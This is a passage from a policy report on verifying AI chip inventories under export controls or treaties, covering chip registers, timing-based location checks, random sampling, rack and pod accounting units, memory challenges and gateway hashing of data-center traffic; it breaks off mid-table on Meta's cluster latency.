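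A register also has to cover chips that no one has installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is about 1.5 times as many as the Abilene campus would hold. A register that opened accounts only when operators switched chips on would leave out this stockpile. Warehouses, freight companies and repair shops therefore need accounts too, even if they never run an AI model.

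A chip register needs to treat scrapping more carefully than an ordinary asset register does. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable silicon from dead circuit boards, so a certificate that an operator has scrapped a board is not enough to close the entry for its chip. The Euratom draft has a category for "retained waste", which stays in a known place within the material balance area where the operator could still retrieve it. The register could have a similar category for dead chips awaiting destruction.

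### How timing checks locate a chip

A register lists where chips should be. To check that without sending an inspector, the verifier can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, and signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

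maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km away by fiber. Detours in the cable and delays in network equipment lengthen the measured time, so the true distance is usually shorter. A slow reply proves little, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. With servers in several places, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

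*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, preferred timing checks to satellite positioning. GPS is much more precise, but a false GPS position is easier to produce. The think tank also recommended combining timing checks with a central chip registry. A chip's location means little unless the verifier knows where the chip was supposed to be.

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Tavenner reports that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria.

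They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. They still see inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. The finding is strong for their question of how to find chips that have left their permitted location under export controls. It doesn't show that timing checks can replace inspectors inside a data center, where the checks are far too inaccurate.

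CSET puts that accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometers. This is precise enough to tell whether a chip is near Dallas or in Shenzhen, but not to identify its building, hall or rack.

All three sites in and around Abilene could fit inside one such circle. If 5,000 chips moved from one site to another, every chip could still pass its timing check, even though the accounts for both sites would be wrong. A chip register must therefore take more precise locations from the operator's rack records and confirm them with inspections.

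The count also depends on each chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but they tested it only on a small scale. Even a 0.1% error rate would misidentify 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000.

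### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

The closest thing to a working chip register now comes from NVIDIA, the largest supplier. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that the company would continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

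According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. Converge Digest's *Nvidia's new GPU Fleet Intelligence platform* adds that the system offers inventory dashboards and historical reports. The software on the customer's machines can read data but not change settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that others can inspect it.

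The tool supports three generations of chip (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but only the two newer ones can provide attestation, a signed report of a chip's identity and condition. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong are Hopper chips, so they couldn't provide attestation even if their owners installed the software. The software also couldn't report on them while they were in boxes.

Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of covered models and no consequence for operators that decline. NVIDIA also didn't say how many of its chips are deployed, so it's unclear what share the 100,000 chips represent. The completed Abilene campus would hold four times as many.

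For an agreement between rival states, control of the tool is a bigger obstacle than coverage. An American company wrote it, the operator runs it and an American agency audits the results. China would be unlikely to accept those results as evidence about American data centers, and the US would be just as wary of a Chinese equivalent. A treaty could use the same record format, but each side would need its own way to check the records.

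The US Congress may extend the idea to exported chips in general. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification. In November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement them, though he has nothing in writing from the company. It is hard to argue that tracking is impossible when one tool already covers 100,000 GPUs.

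### Checking a random sample

No inspector needs to look at every chip. Suppose a fraction *p* of the register's entries are wrong because the chip isn't where the register places it. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one wrong entry is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

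As a rule of thumb, the number of entries an inspector must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error is three divided by the fault rate. That is about 300 entries if 1% are wrong, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are wrong.

The size of the stock doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks detect a 1% fault rate equally well among 100,000 chips or 5 million. But 1% is 1,000 chips in the first case and 50,000 in the second, so the parties should first decide how many missing chips would matter. If the answer is 5,000, that is 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site, and an inspector needs only 59 checks to detect the problem with the same confidence. In a national register of 5 million chips, it is 0.1% of entries and takes 3,000 checks, which is still modest work for a whole country.

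Smaller shortfalls take more checking to find. The 40 chips missing from the earlier item balance of 101,500 are about 0.04% of the stock, and an inspector would have to check more than 7,000 chips for a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall. For a shortfall that small, a full electronic count followed by selective inspection may take less work than sampling alone.

The checks also have to be independent. Chips in the same rack may go missing together, so the inspector has to draw chips from across the whole register, even though this means visiting many more racks than checking every chip in a few. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, and that they came from 14 complete racks out of about 1,400. An inspector who checked all 288 chips listed in four randomly chosen racks would find an empty rack only about 4% of the time.

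An inspector who samples from the register can discover that listed chips are missing, but can't find chips that the operator has but didn't list. To find those, the inspector has to pick positions on the floor at random and look up the chips there in the register.

Cankaya explains why sampling can deter violations even when each check covers very little. A state that wants to keep a violation secret fails if it is caught once, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Repeated sampling makes detection more likely. A 1% shortfall that persists through four quarterly samples of 300 chips has less than a one in 100,000 chance of escaping all four.

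Cankaya also warns that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating or a malfunction. Clerical errors in a register create the same problem. If an honest operator's records are wrong for 0.5% of chips, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. If an agreement treated any mismatch as a violation, even honest operators would soon face accusations. The agreement should instead give the operator a fixed period to locate the chip, and require a larger sample or a full count if the operator can't.

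### Repairs as inventory changes

Those clerical errors are likely because large clusters change every day. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that a training job of that size has a failure every 18 minutes. That comes to 80 a day, or 2,400 in a 30-day month.

Far fewer than 2,400 chips are swapped, however. The same engineers classified 678 interruptions during training on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPU itself, including its memory, caused 214 of them, or 32%. Other causes included software bugs, cables, storage drives and planned maintenance. Some device connection problems also involved GPUs, so the true share may be somewhat higher. But one faulty machine can interrupt training many times. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

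A 32% share of 2,400 monthly failures is about 760 chip-related faults. Meta measured a lower rate on the smaller job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would have about 29 interruptions a day and about 270 chip-related faults a month. A verifier might therefore expect an operator of this size to report replacing a few hundred chips a month, and a report of zero or 5,000 would be suspicious.

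Each replacement needs at least two entries, one for the chip that comes out and one for the chip that goes in. If technicians swap a whole tray of four chips to fix one, they create eight entries, and three of the removed chips still work. At 760 faults a month, that makes about 6,000 entries. Software can handle this easily, but only if technicians scan every part they move.

Many recoveries from failure don't involve moving any chips. Meta keeps some GPUs on standby and assigns them to a job when others fail, so the set of chips doing the training changes within minutes. The chip register should not record these reassignments, although a record of which chips did which work would have to include them.

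The verifier can also reduce the reporting work by requiring reports only when chips enter or leave a building. If the building has its own spare-parts store and repair room, a failed chip can go from rack to shelf to workbench without changing the building's total. The operator would then report only chips that arrive as new stock or go back to the maker. The verifier would ask for the operator's detailed history only for a sample of chips.

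### Small and scattered holdings

Some AI chips are outside large clusters. A university, hospital or start-up may own a single server with eight chips, and a separate inspection program for each owner would waste effort. But ignoring these owners would be risky. Together, 2,000 laboratories with eight chips each would own 16,000 chips, and Kondi identifies university purchases as one of the ways restricted chips reach China.

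Nuclear safeguards group small holders together. The European Commission draft classes a place that customarily uses less than one "effective kilogram" as a "location outside facilities" rather than an ordinary installation. A "catch-all" material balance area combines several holders of small amounts into one such location. The draft also allows a national version, in which all included users count together as one site.

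The effective kilogram is a weighted unit. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, but the weight of uranium enriched to 1% or more is multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 400 kg of uranium at 5% enrichment also counts as one. A chip agreement could similarly weight chips by their peak arithmetic rate in a stated number format, so that a university with 50 old chips isn't treated like a company with 50 new ones.

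INFCIRC/153 also requires less of small holders. Under paragraph 49, the state gives the user's name and address, a general description of the use and location, and an outline of the accounting procedures. Paragraph 79 allows one routine inspection a year where neither the stock nor the annual throughput exceeds five effective kilograms.

Paragraph 37 lets a state ask for exemptions for small quantities but caps the total for the whole country, for example at one kilogram of plutonium and other special fissionable material. An AI agreement should also have a national cap. Without one, if the agreement exempted every holder with fewer than 100 chips, a thousand holders could keep almost 100,000 chips outside the accounts.

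A catch-all unit for chips could therefore consist of one national list, with an annual declaration from each holder and random checks across the list. A holder that grew past the threshold would move to its own account, and the catch-all would record the transferred chips as a decrease. The verifier can't guard the entrances to 2,000 laboratories, so this unit depends on sales records and sampling far more than a data center does. It therefore suits small numbers of chips whose temporary absence wouldn't endanger the agreement.

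### A correct count says nothing about use

Even a perfect register, like any item balance, doesn't show what the chips compute or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it ran regional cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

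Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. This can happen even when every chip is accounted for. US regulators have responded with separate rules on remote access, because a rule about where chips may go doesn't cover a customer who uses them over a network.

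A register could list any customer who rents a large block of chips for months, because such a lease gives the customer much of what a buyer would get. That would help a verifier decide which sites to examine first. The verifier would still need the chip-hour balance and evidence about the work to check what the customer did with the chips.

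## Using racks and pods as the unit

A single chip can't hold a frontier model, so an account has to cover a group of chips that runs the whole model to include both the questions that go in and the answers that come out. Manufacturers now sell these groups as racks and pods.

### Why chips that share a model need a faster network

A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least four of these chips. A model with ten trillion needs at least 35. Operators use more in practice because the chips also have to store data about each user's conversation.

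One common way to divide a model is to give each chip part of every layer. Each chip calculates its share of a layer, and the chips must combine their partial results before starting the next one. They repeat this for every layer and every token (a word or part of a word). Chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data, which Epoch AI gives as a reason why large clusters achieve only a fraction of their peak rate.

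Many recent models need even more communication. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, or "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, explain that any chip may then have to send a token to any other. (A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own AI chip.)

Designers therefore connect these chips with a separate network, and bandwidth falls sharply outside it. For each chip in the NVIDIA rack, bandwidth falls from 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) to 0.45 TB/s, the nearly sevenfold drop mentioned earlier. The drop is steeper for Google's TPU 8t. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* lists each chip's bandwidth as 19.2 terabits per second inside its pod and 400 gigabits per second outside, a factor of 48. NVIDIA's figures add up both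 directions of a link and Google's may not, so the two drops are only roughly comparable.

Cabling limits how far the fast network can reach. In a 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu of the Chinese chip and network company Huawei said that copper cables are fast but can connect two cabinets at most, while existing optical cables reach further but are less reliable. He said Huawei's redesigned optical links could cover more than 200 meters, which is enough to spread one scale-up domain over a whole room.

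### The systems in use in late 2026

| System | AI chips in one domain | Physical form | Bandwidth inside, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1 rack | 3 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 300 racks | 2.4 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152, with up to 1,024 active | 36 groups of 32 chips | 2.4 TB/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 16 racks | about 0.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950, demonstration system | 1,024 | 16 compute cabinets | 2 TB/s |
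| Huawei Ascend 950, full design | 8,192 | 128 compute and 32 communication cabinets | 2 TB/s |

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is in full production and is liquid-cooled, with water entering at up to 45°C. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 guide* gives a reported power draw of 190–230 kW, which NVIDIA hasn't confirmed but which fits Supermicro's figure of 227 kW. Equipment ratings can be well above actual power draw, so they are a poor substitute for metered readings. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four 110 kW power shelves, or 440 kW in total, presumably to leave a reserve if one fails. A verifier who estimated the number of chips from that rating would get about twice the true number.

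Google designed the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for inference. It announced both chips in April 2026, and Vahdat said in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that customers would be able to use them later that year. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports 300 racks in an 8t pod, which works out at 32 chips per rack. A pod of the previous generation, Ironwood, has 9,216 liquid-cooled chips, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

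Huawei makes weaker chips and joins more of them together. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" (its name for a scale-up domain) of the older Ascend 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Each holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 supernodes hold 384,000 chips if all are full and fewer if not. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers in China on September 30 and overseas on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

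### The case for counting racks

An NVL72 rack is a good unit to count because the buyer receives it as one machine. GIGABYTE's parts list for the rack includes the compute trays, the power shelves, a shared bar that distributes the current, the NVLink cables that form the fast network, and the liquid cooling. Installing a rack takes a delivery, a power feed and a coolant connection, and each leaves its own record. An inspector can also count 1,400 racks by walking past them, which isn't possible with the roughly 100,000 chips inside.

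The single power feed also helps with the time balance, because the operator can disconnect 72 chips at once. A rack unplugged for a day adds 1,728 chip-hours of verified idle time.

Inspectors could seal a rack so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research into specialized seals and camera systems for AI chips that are already in use. Sealing a rack is harder than sealing a nuclear storage container because technicians have to open racks for repairs. At the earlier estimates of 270 to 760 chip faults a month in a 100,000-chip cluster, they would have to open the average rack every two to five months. Each repair would need a record of the old seal, the parts that moved and the new seal.

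Cankaya doesn't expect seals alone to hold up against a capable state, and would add cameras, sensors or even vetted guards. That seems right for a treaty between rivals. A seal is still useful in ordinary accounting, because inspectors who find it intact don't have to recount the chips behind it.

The rack's bigger weakness is that it isn't a standard quantity of computing. A full rack holds 72 of NVIDIA's chips or 32 of Google's, and Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives 64 for Huawei's. The chips' speeds differ even more. At 4-bit precision, the makers' figures imply a peak of about 2,520 petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) for the NVIDIA rack, 403 for the Google rack and 128 for the Huawei cabinet. If the US and China agreed to equal numbers of racks, the newest American rack could have about 20 times the peak rate of its Chinese counterpart. The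 parties would have to convert racks into chips and then weight the chips.

Racks from the same maker can differ even when they hold the same number of GPUs. A rack of nine conventional servers holds 72 Rubin GPUs, as an NVL72 does, but they are split into nine small domains instead of forming one large one. The two racks would count equally in an inventory, though they aren't equally useful for running a very large model.

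### A pod-sized boundary for inference

A verifier who wants to check the work chips do, as well as the chips themselves, needs a boundary with little traffic across it. Cankaya proposes putting untrusted machines inside a perimeter and letting them communicate with the outside only over links with network taps. Cankaya argues that for inference, this perimeter can be as small as a pod of a few hundred AI chips. Four NVL72 racks, with 288 chips, would be about the right size.

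A pod like this can hold a complete model, so the heavy exchange of partial results and the key-value (KV) cache both stay inside it. The KV cache is stored data that saves the chips from reprocessing a whole conversation for each new token. The traffic crossing the boundary consists of users' questions, the model's answers, files and scheduling instructions. Cankaya considers the tokens the most important part of this traffic because they identify what the chips were doing.

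Those tokens contain very little data. If each chip in the 288-chip pod produces 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the pod produces about 1.2 megabytes per second. Even if packaging and other traffic made that 100 times larger, it would be only about a millionth of the 130 TB/s that the chips' outside network connections could carry. Cankaya's cost estimate for taps uses a similar allowance of 100 times the expected user traffic. Nobody has yet established the real mix of traffic, so that allowance needs testing in a working data center.

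The pod also has to contain every kind of chip that the model uses. Inference has two stages, processing the prompt (prefill) and generating the answer one token at a time (decode), and Xu described separate Ascend 950 chips for each. If an operator put these chips in different pods, the KV cache would have to cross the pod boundary for every request, and most of the advantage of a small perimeter would be lost.

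### Why training needs a larger boundary

Large training runs spread over many pods, which have to keep their copies of the model identical. After each step, the pods average their corrections to the model's parameters, an operation called all-reduce. For a trillion-parameter model, with two bytes per correction, each pod has to send at least about 2 TB per step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 200 GB per second, more than 1,000 times the generous estimate for the inference pod.

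Cankaya sees two ways to deal with this. The first is to enlarge the perimeter, possibly until it surrounds the whole cluster that a run uses, so that the averaging takes place inside. The accounting unit then becomes a hall or a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire between that unit and the outside world. Even a building is too small for a run that uses several sites.

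The second option is to keep small pods and tap the fast links between them. This costs more, and any device that processes the traffic in transit would slow training. The traffic also consists mostly of large arrays of numbers, which are hard to interpret without a record of the work that produced them. Taps would probably have to examine random samples of the light in the fibers instead of capturing everything. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple optical splitters work at these speeds, and Cankaya expects the result to determine whether such taps will be practical soon.

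Enlarging the perimeter looks safer for now because it doesn't depend on that result. But a verifier who watches only the edge of a 100,000-chip cluster can't see what each pod did. A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

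Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases. Some pods generate large numbers of answers, which looks like inference, while other chips use the scored answers to update the model. The inference pods therefore need updated copies of the model repeatedly. At one byte per parameter, each copy of a trillion-parameter model is a 1 TB file that has to cross the tapped link. A pod that loads a new copy every hour is probably helping to train a model, whatever the operator declares.

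Cankaya leaves the size of the unit for the operator and verifier to negotiate. They will also need a rule for pods that change use. Operators move hardware between serving customers and training, and a pod that joins a training run has to open the fast links that its perimeter kept closed. The simplest rule would be for the operator to report the change, close the pod's account and transfer its chips to the training cluster's account. If pods changed use every night, the parties would do better to use the whole training cluster as the unit from the start.

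### Checking what is in a pod's memory

Taps record only data that moves, so they miss a model that sits in memory without producing traffic. Cankaya therefore considers adding memory challenges as an option. The verifier asks a machine for the contents of randomly chosen places in its memory and measures how long the answer takes. A fast, correct answer is evidence that the machine holds the data the operator declared.

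Timing matters because distance adds delay. By Cankaya's figures, reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, the delay varies randomly by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. The difference should therefore be measurable, though Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated this.

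Inside a pod, the difference in delay can become too small to be useful. One hop between machines on Huawei's network takes 200 nanoseconds, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). That is about as long as a local memory read and well within the random variation. Huawei's press release, published by AAP as *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing at MWC Barcelona*, also advertises unified memory addressing, which lets programs treat the memory of up to 8,192 chips as one pool.

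Cankaya uses the term "response-time domain" for a group of memory locations that a verifier can't tell apart by timing their responses. The size of the domain depends partly on where the verifier puts its measuring probes. Probes next to each server can distinguish more locations than a probe at the edge of the pod, but they cost more to install. Cankaya expects one probe per scale-up domain to cost far less than the hardware it monitors.

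A verifier can avoid the problem by testing the whole domain at once. The operator disconnects the pod from outside memory and fills all the memory inside with random data that can't be compressed. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the memory is full of this data, there is no room for an old model, and it doesn't matter which server gave each answer. Like a physical inventory in a nuclear plant, this test establishes the contents of the whole unit at a known time.

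An NVL72 rack has up to 75 TB of working memory across its GPUs and general-purpose processors. Filling it at 50 GB per second would take 25 minutes, which agrees with Cankaya's estimate of tens of minutes for a pod. Filling the solid-state drives would take hours. If every rack in a 100,000-chip cluster spent half an hour a month on the memory test, the tests would use 50,000 of the 72 million available chip-hours, or 0.07%. Adding three hours for the drives would raise that to about 0.5%, which is still tolerable.

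### Whether the boundary stays in place

Google's pods are the hardest to draw a fixed boundary around, because software can change which racks work together. The racks connect through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another without anyone moving a cable. ServeTheHome reports that Google can form a "slice" of any size or shape within the 9,600-chip pod. When a chip fails, the system replaces it with a spare and resumes from a saved copy of the work. Vahdat says this reconfiguration needs no human intervention.

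An account for each slice would have to open and close as jobs start and finish. The whole pod is a much better unit, because its 300 racks stay the same however the switches group them. The operator could still monitor a slice of 256 chips as an inference pod, but the verifier would need proof that the switches kept it separate the whole time.

The accounts also need to include spare chips. The TPU 8i pod has 36 groups of 32 chips, or 1,152 in total, but Gupta and Mugazambi give a maximum of 1,024 active chips. If the verifier counted all 1,152 as available and the operator declared work for 1,024, 11% of the chip-hours would be unexplained even though nothing was wrong. The inventory should list every chip, and the time balance should list the inactive ones as idle.

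New products change the boundary more slowly but by larger amounts. For example, NVIDIA plans to move from 72 to 576 chips per domain. Huawei's plans have moved in both directions. In 2025, Xu announced up to 8,192 chips for an Ascend 950 domain and 15,488 for the Ascend 960. A year later, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, gave the maximums as 1,024 and 4,096. ChinaTechNews still gives 8,192 as the limit of the Ascend 950 design, so the smaller number may describe what Huawei sells now. If a treaty counted "supernodes", its estimate of the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of eight.

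Rack names are also an unreliable guide to chip counts. Xu called NVIDIA's 2026 rack the "NVL144" and compared chip counts on that basis, but NVIDIA now sells a Vera Rubin rack as the NVL72. The older name probably counted pieces of silicon instead of packages.

The accounts can stay accurate as domains grow if every entry includes the number of chips. Suppose an operator connects eight Huawei systems of 1,024 chips each to make one of 8,192. Seven accounts close, their chips move into the eighth, and the operator's total chip count doesn't change. If the agreement counted only domains, seven of the eight would seem to have disappeared.

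### Counting racks and chips in one hall

In an invented example, a hall about the size of those at Abilene has 174 NVL72 racks. Most are full, but technicians have removed a tray from each of six racks and are still installing another eight racks.

| Hardware in the hall | Racks | Chips at 72 per rack | Chips present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full racks | 160 | 11,520 | 11,520 |
| Racks with one tray out for repair | 6 | 432 | 408 |
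| Racks half filled during installation | 8 | 576 | 288 |
| Ten spare trays on a shelf | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 12,528 | 12,256 |

The rack count overstates the inventory by 272 chips, or about 2%. The error in the time balance is larger because the 40 spare chips aren't in a rack and can't do any work. A verifier who multiplied racks by 72 would count 312 more chips than the racks hold, which adds 225,000 chip-hours a month. If all 32 halls of a campus like Abilene had the same error, the operator would have to explain 7.2 million chip-hours that never existed. That is more than the 6.9 million that were enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in the earlier example.

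The error can also hide a real loss. If every rack were missing one tray, 696 chips would be gone, but the inspector would still count 174 racks.

Inspectors can fix this without reading every serial number. The operator can declare the number of chips in each rack, and the inspector can count all the racks and open a random sample. Suppose 500 chips are missing, one tray from each of 125 racks. Opening three racks gives a 98% chance of finding a gap. If about the same number are missing from only 14 half-empty racks, the inspector has to open 33 racks for a 95% chance.

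Power meters help most when a rack is missing many of its trays. A half-empty rack can't draw much more than half the usual power at full load, so an inspector could use the meter readings to decide which racks to open first. A single missing tray lowers a rack's power by only about 6%, which is easy to confuse with a change in workload.

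## Using data halls and buildings as the unit

Inspectors who count racks still have to open some of them. If the unit is a hall or building, they can also watch its boundary, because people, hardware and data can cross it only through a few doors, loading docks and cable entry points that the operator can list.

### Watching the doors

The amount of hardware entering and leaving a building is small enough to check. At the fault rates estimated earlier, roughly 5 to 13 failed chips a day would leave a building with 50,000 chips, even if the operator repaired none on site. New racks arrive in larger batches, but the whole building holds only about 700 racks.

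*If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on AI treaties, describes a precedent from arms control. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. A GPU is far smaller than a missile, so inspectors at a data center would have to check boxes and bags as well as trucks. But an AI agreement could probably tolerate a few missing chips, whereas even one banned missile mattered.

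Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors set up security cameras as well as count chips, and inspectors with physical access could start immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Occasional visits are enough to count chips but not to guard a boundary, because anything could be moved in or out between visits.

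Cankaya therefore proposes that the verifier monitor some things continuously and sample others. The verifier would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the devices they handle inside, and the cabling of its own equipment. Sensors would also detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, but would send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts at random.

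The building also needs an inventory. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 nuclear verification tools with possible AI equivalents. One tool, the physical inventory listing, itemizes the nuclear material in a facility or material balance area. Krawec's AI version is a confidential hardware report for each data center, covering chips, processors, memory, storage, cooling and networking equipment. The networking equipment matters more for a building than for a rack, since any switch with an outside connection is another way in or out of the building. Krawec rates the idea as conceptually sound but not very feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports. That objection applies to every unit in this report, so it isn't a reason to prefer a smaller one.

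Counting by hall is more precise than counting by building because each hall holds fewer chips. But halls under one roof often share corridors, spare parts and network rooms, so people and equipment usually cross a hall's boundary more often than the building's. If one operator runs the whole building, it is usually better to post guards at the outer wall, and the building's inventory can list each hall separately.

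### Fingerprinting the data that crosses the wall

Guards can't see what passes along a cable, so Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between the data center and the outside world. The proposal relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A hash changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can turn it back into the original.

A user's question reaches the building encrypted. The operator decrypts it and passes it through the gateway, which hashes the contents and forwards them to the chips. The answer returns by the same route. The gateway also standardizes packet headers and timing to minimize the information in the stream that a later check can't cover.

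Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate optical fiber. A passive splitter on that fiber gives the operator an identical copy. The operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else left the building. This removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, which rival states would find very hard to build. Each side relies on its own electronics, and both can inspect the splitter, a simple piece of glass.

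The operator keeps the original data and a record of which questions and answers each hash covers. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the data behind them to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and hash the result. If the new hash matches the old one, the chips must have done the work the operator declared.

The sampling works as it does for a chip register. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whatever the size of the data center.

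The amount of data is manageable too. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of data per token, Cankaya and colleagues calculate an outgoing flow of about 40 GB per second. Storing a year of this data would take about 1,260 petabytes (PB) of disk space and cost around €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token is sent in its own wrapper and that the operator compresses nothing.

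The parties also have to choose how much data each hash covers. If the gateway hashed every packet, the verifier would have to store about 200 PB of hashes a year. If it produced one hash a month, the verifier would store almost nothing, but checking that hash would mean repeating a month of work. Hashing very little data at a time also creates a privacy problem, because the verifier could guess a few words of text and test the guess against the hash. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

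### What the gateway assumes and leaves out

The gateway scheme depends on physical monitoring with guards and cameras. If the building had another connection to the outside, the hashes would cover only part of its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues treat site security as a separate problem.

They also assume that the data center serves answers to outside customers. Inference suits the method because the gateway has already recorded the question behind each answer. In training, chips may run for a long time before they produce anything that leaves the building.

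Traffic between machines inside the building never reaches the gateway. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. In the time balance, the random checks support the entry for declared work, but the verifier still has to find out whether that work accounts for all the available chip-hours. Cankaya and colleagues recommend separate utilisation checks for this. They leave the replay method, the legality of the work and the search for undeclared data centers to others.

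Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware, and a treaty shouldn't depend on it until someone has. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and the 40 GB per second in their example is roughly 8,000 times as much. Other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second, and an operator could spread the load over many gateways, which makes this gap less serious. A demonstration would need only one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, and the designers expect it to take a small team a few months.

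### Where Meta's training runs cross the wall

A gateway at a building's wall is most useful if the whole cluster is inside the building. At Meta, this was true only briefly. In late 2023, Meta built two clusters of 24,000 H100 GPUs, each designed to use all the power available in one building (Meta, 2025). When researchers asked for another tenfold increase, the company emptied five buildings of their existing equipment and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 GPUs.

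Salpekar and colleagues describe how Meta connects a cluster of this kind. Switches join racks into "AI zones", which needn't match rooms. Another layer of switches joins the zones in a building, and a mesh of links joins the buildings into one network. Latency, the delay before a message arrives, rises at each level.

| Location of the two GPUs | Latency compared with the same rack |
|---|---|
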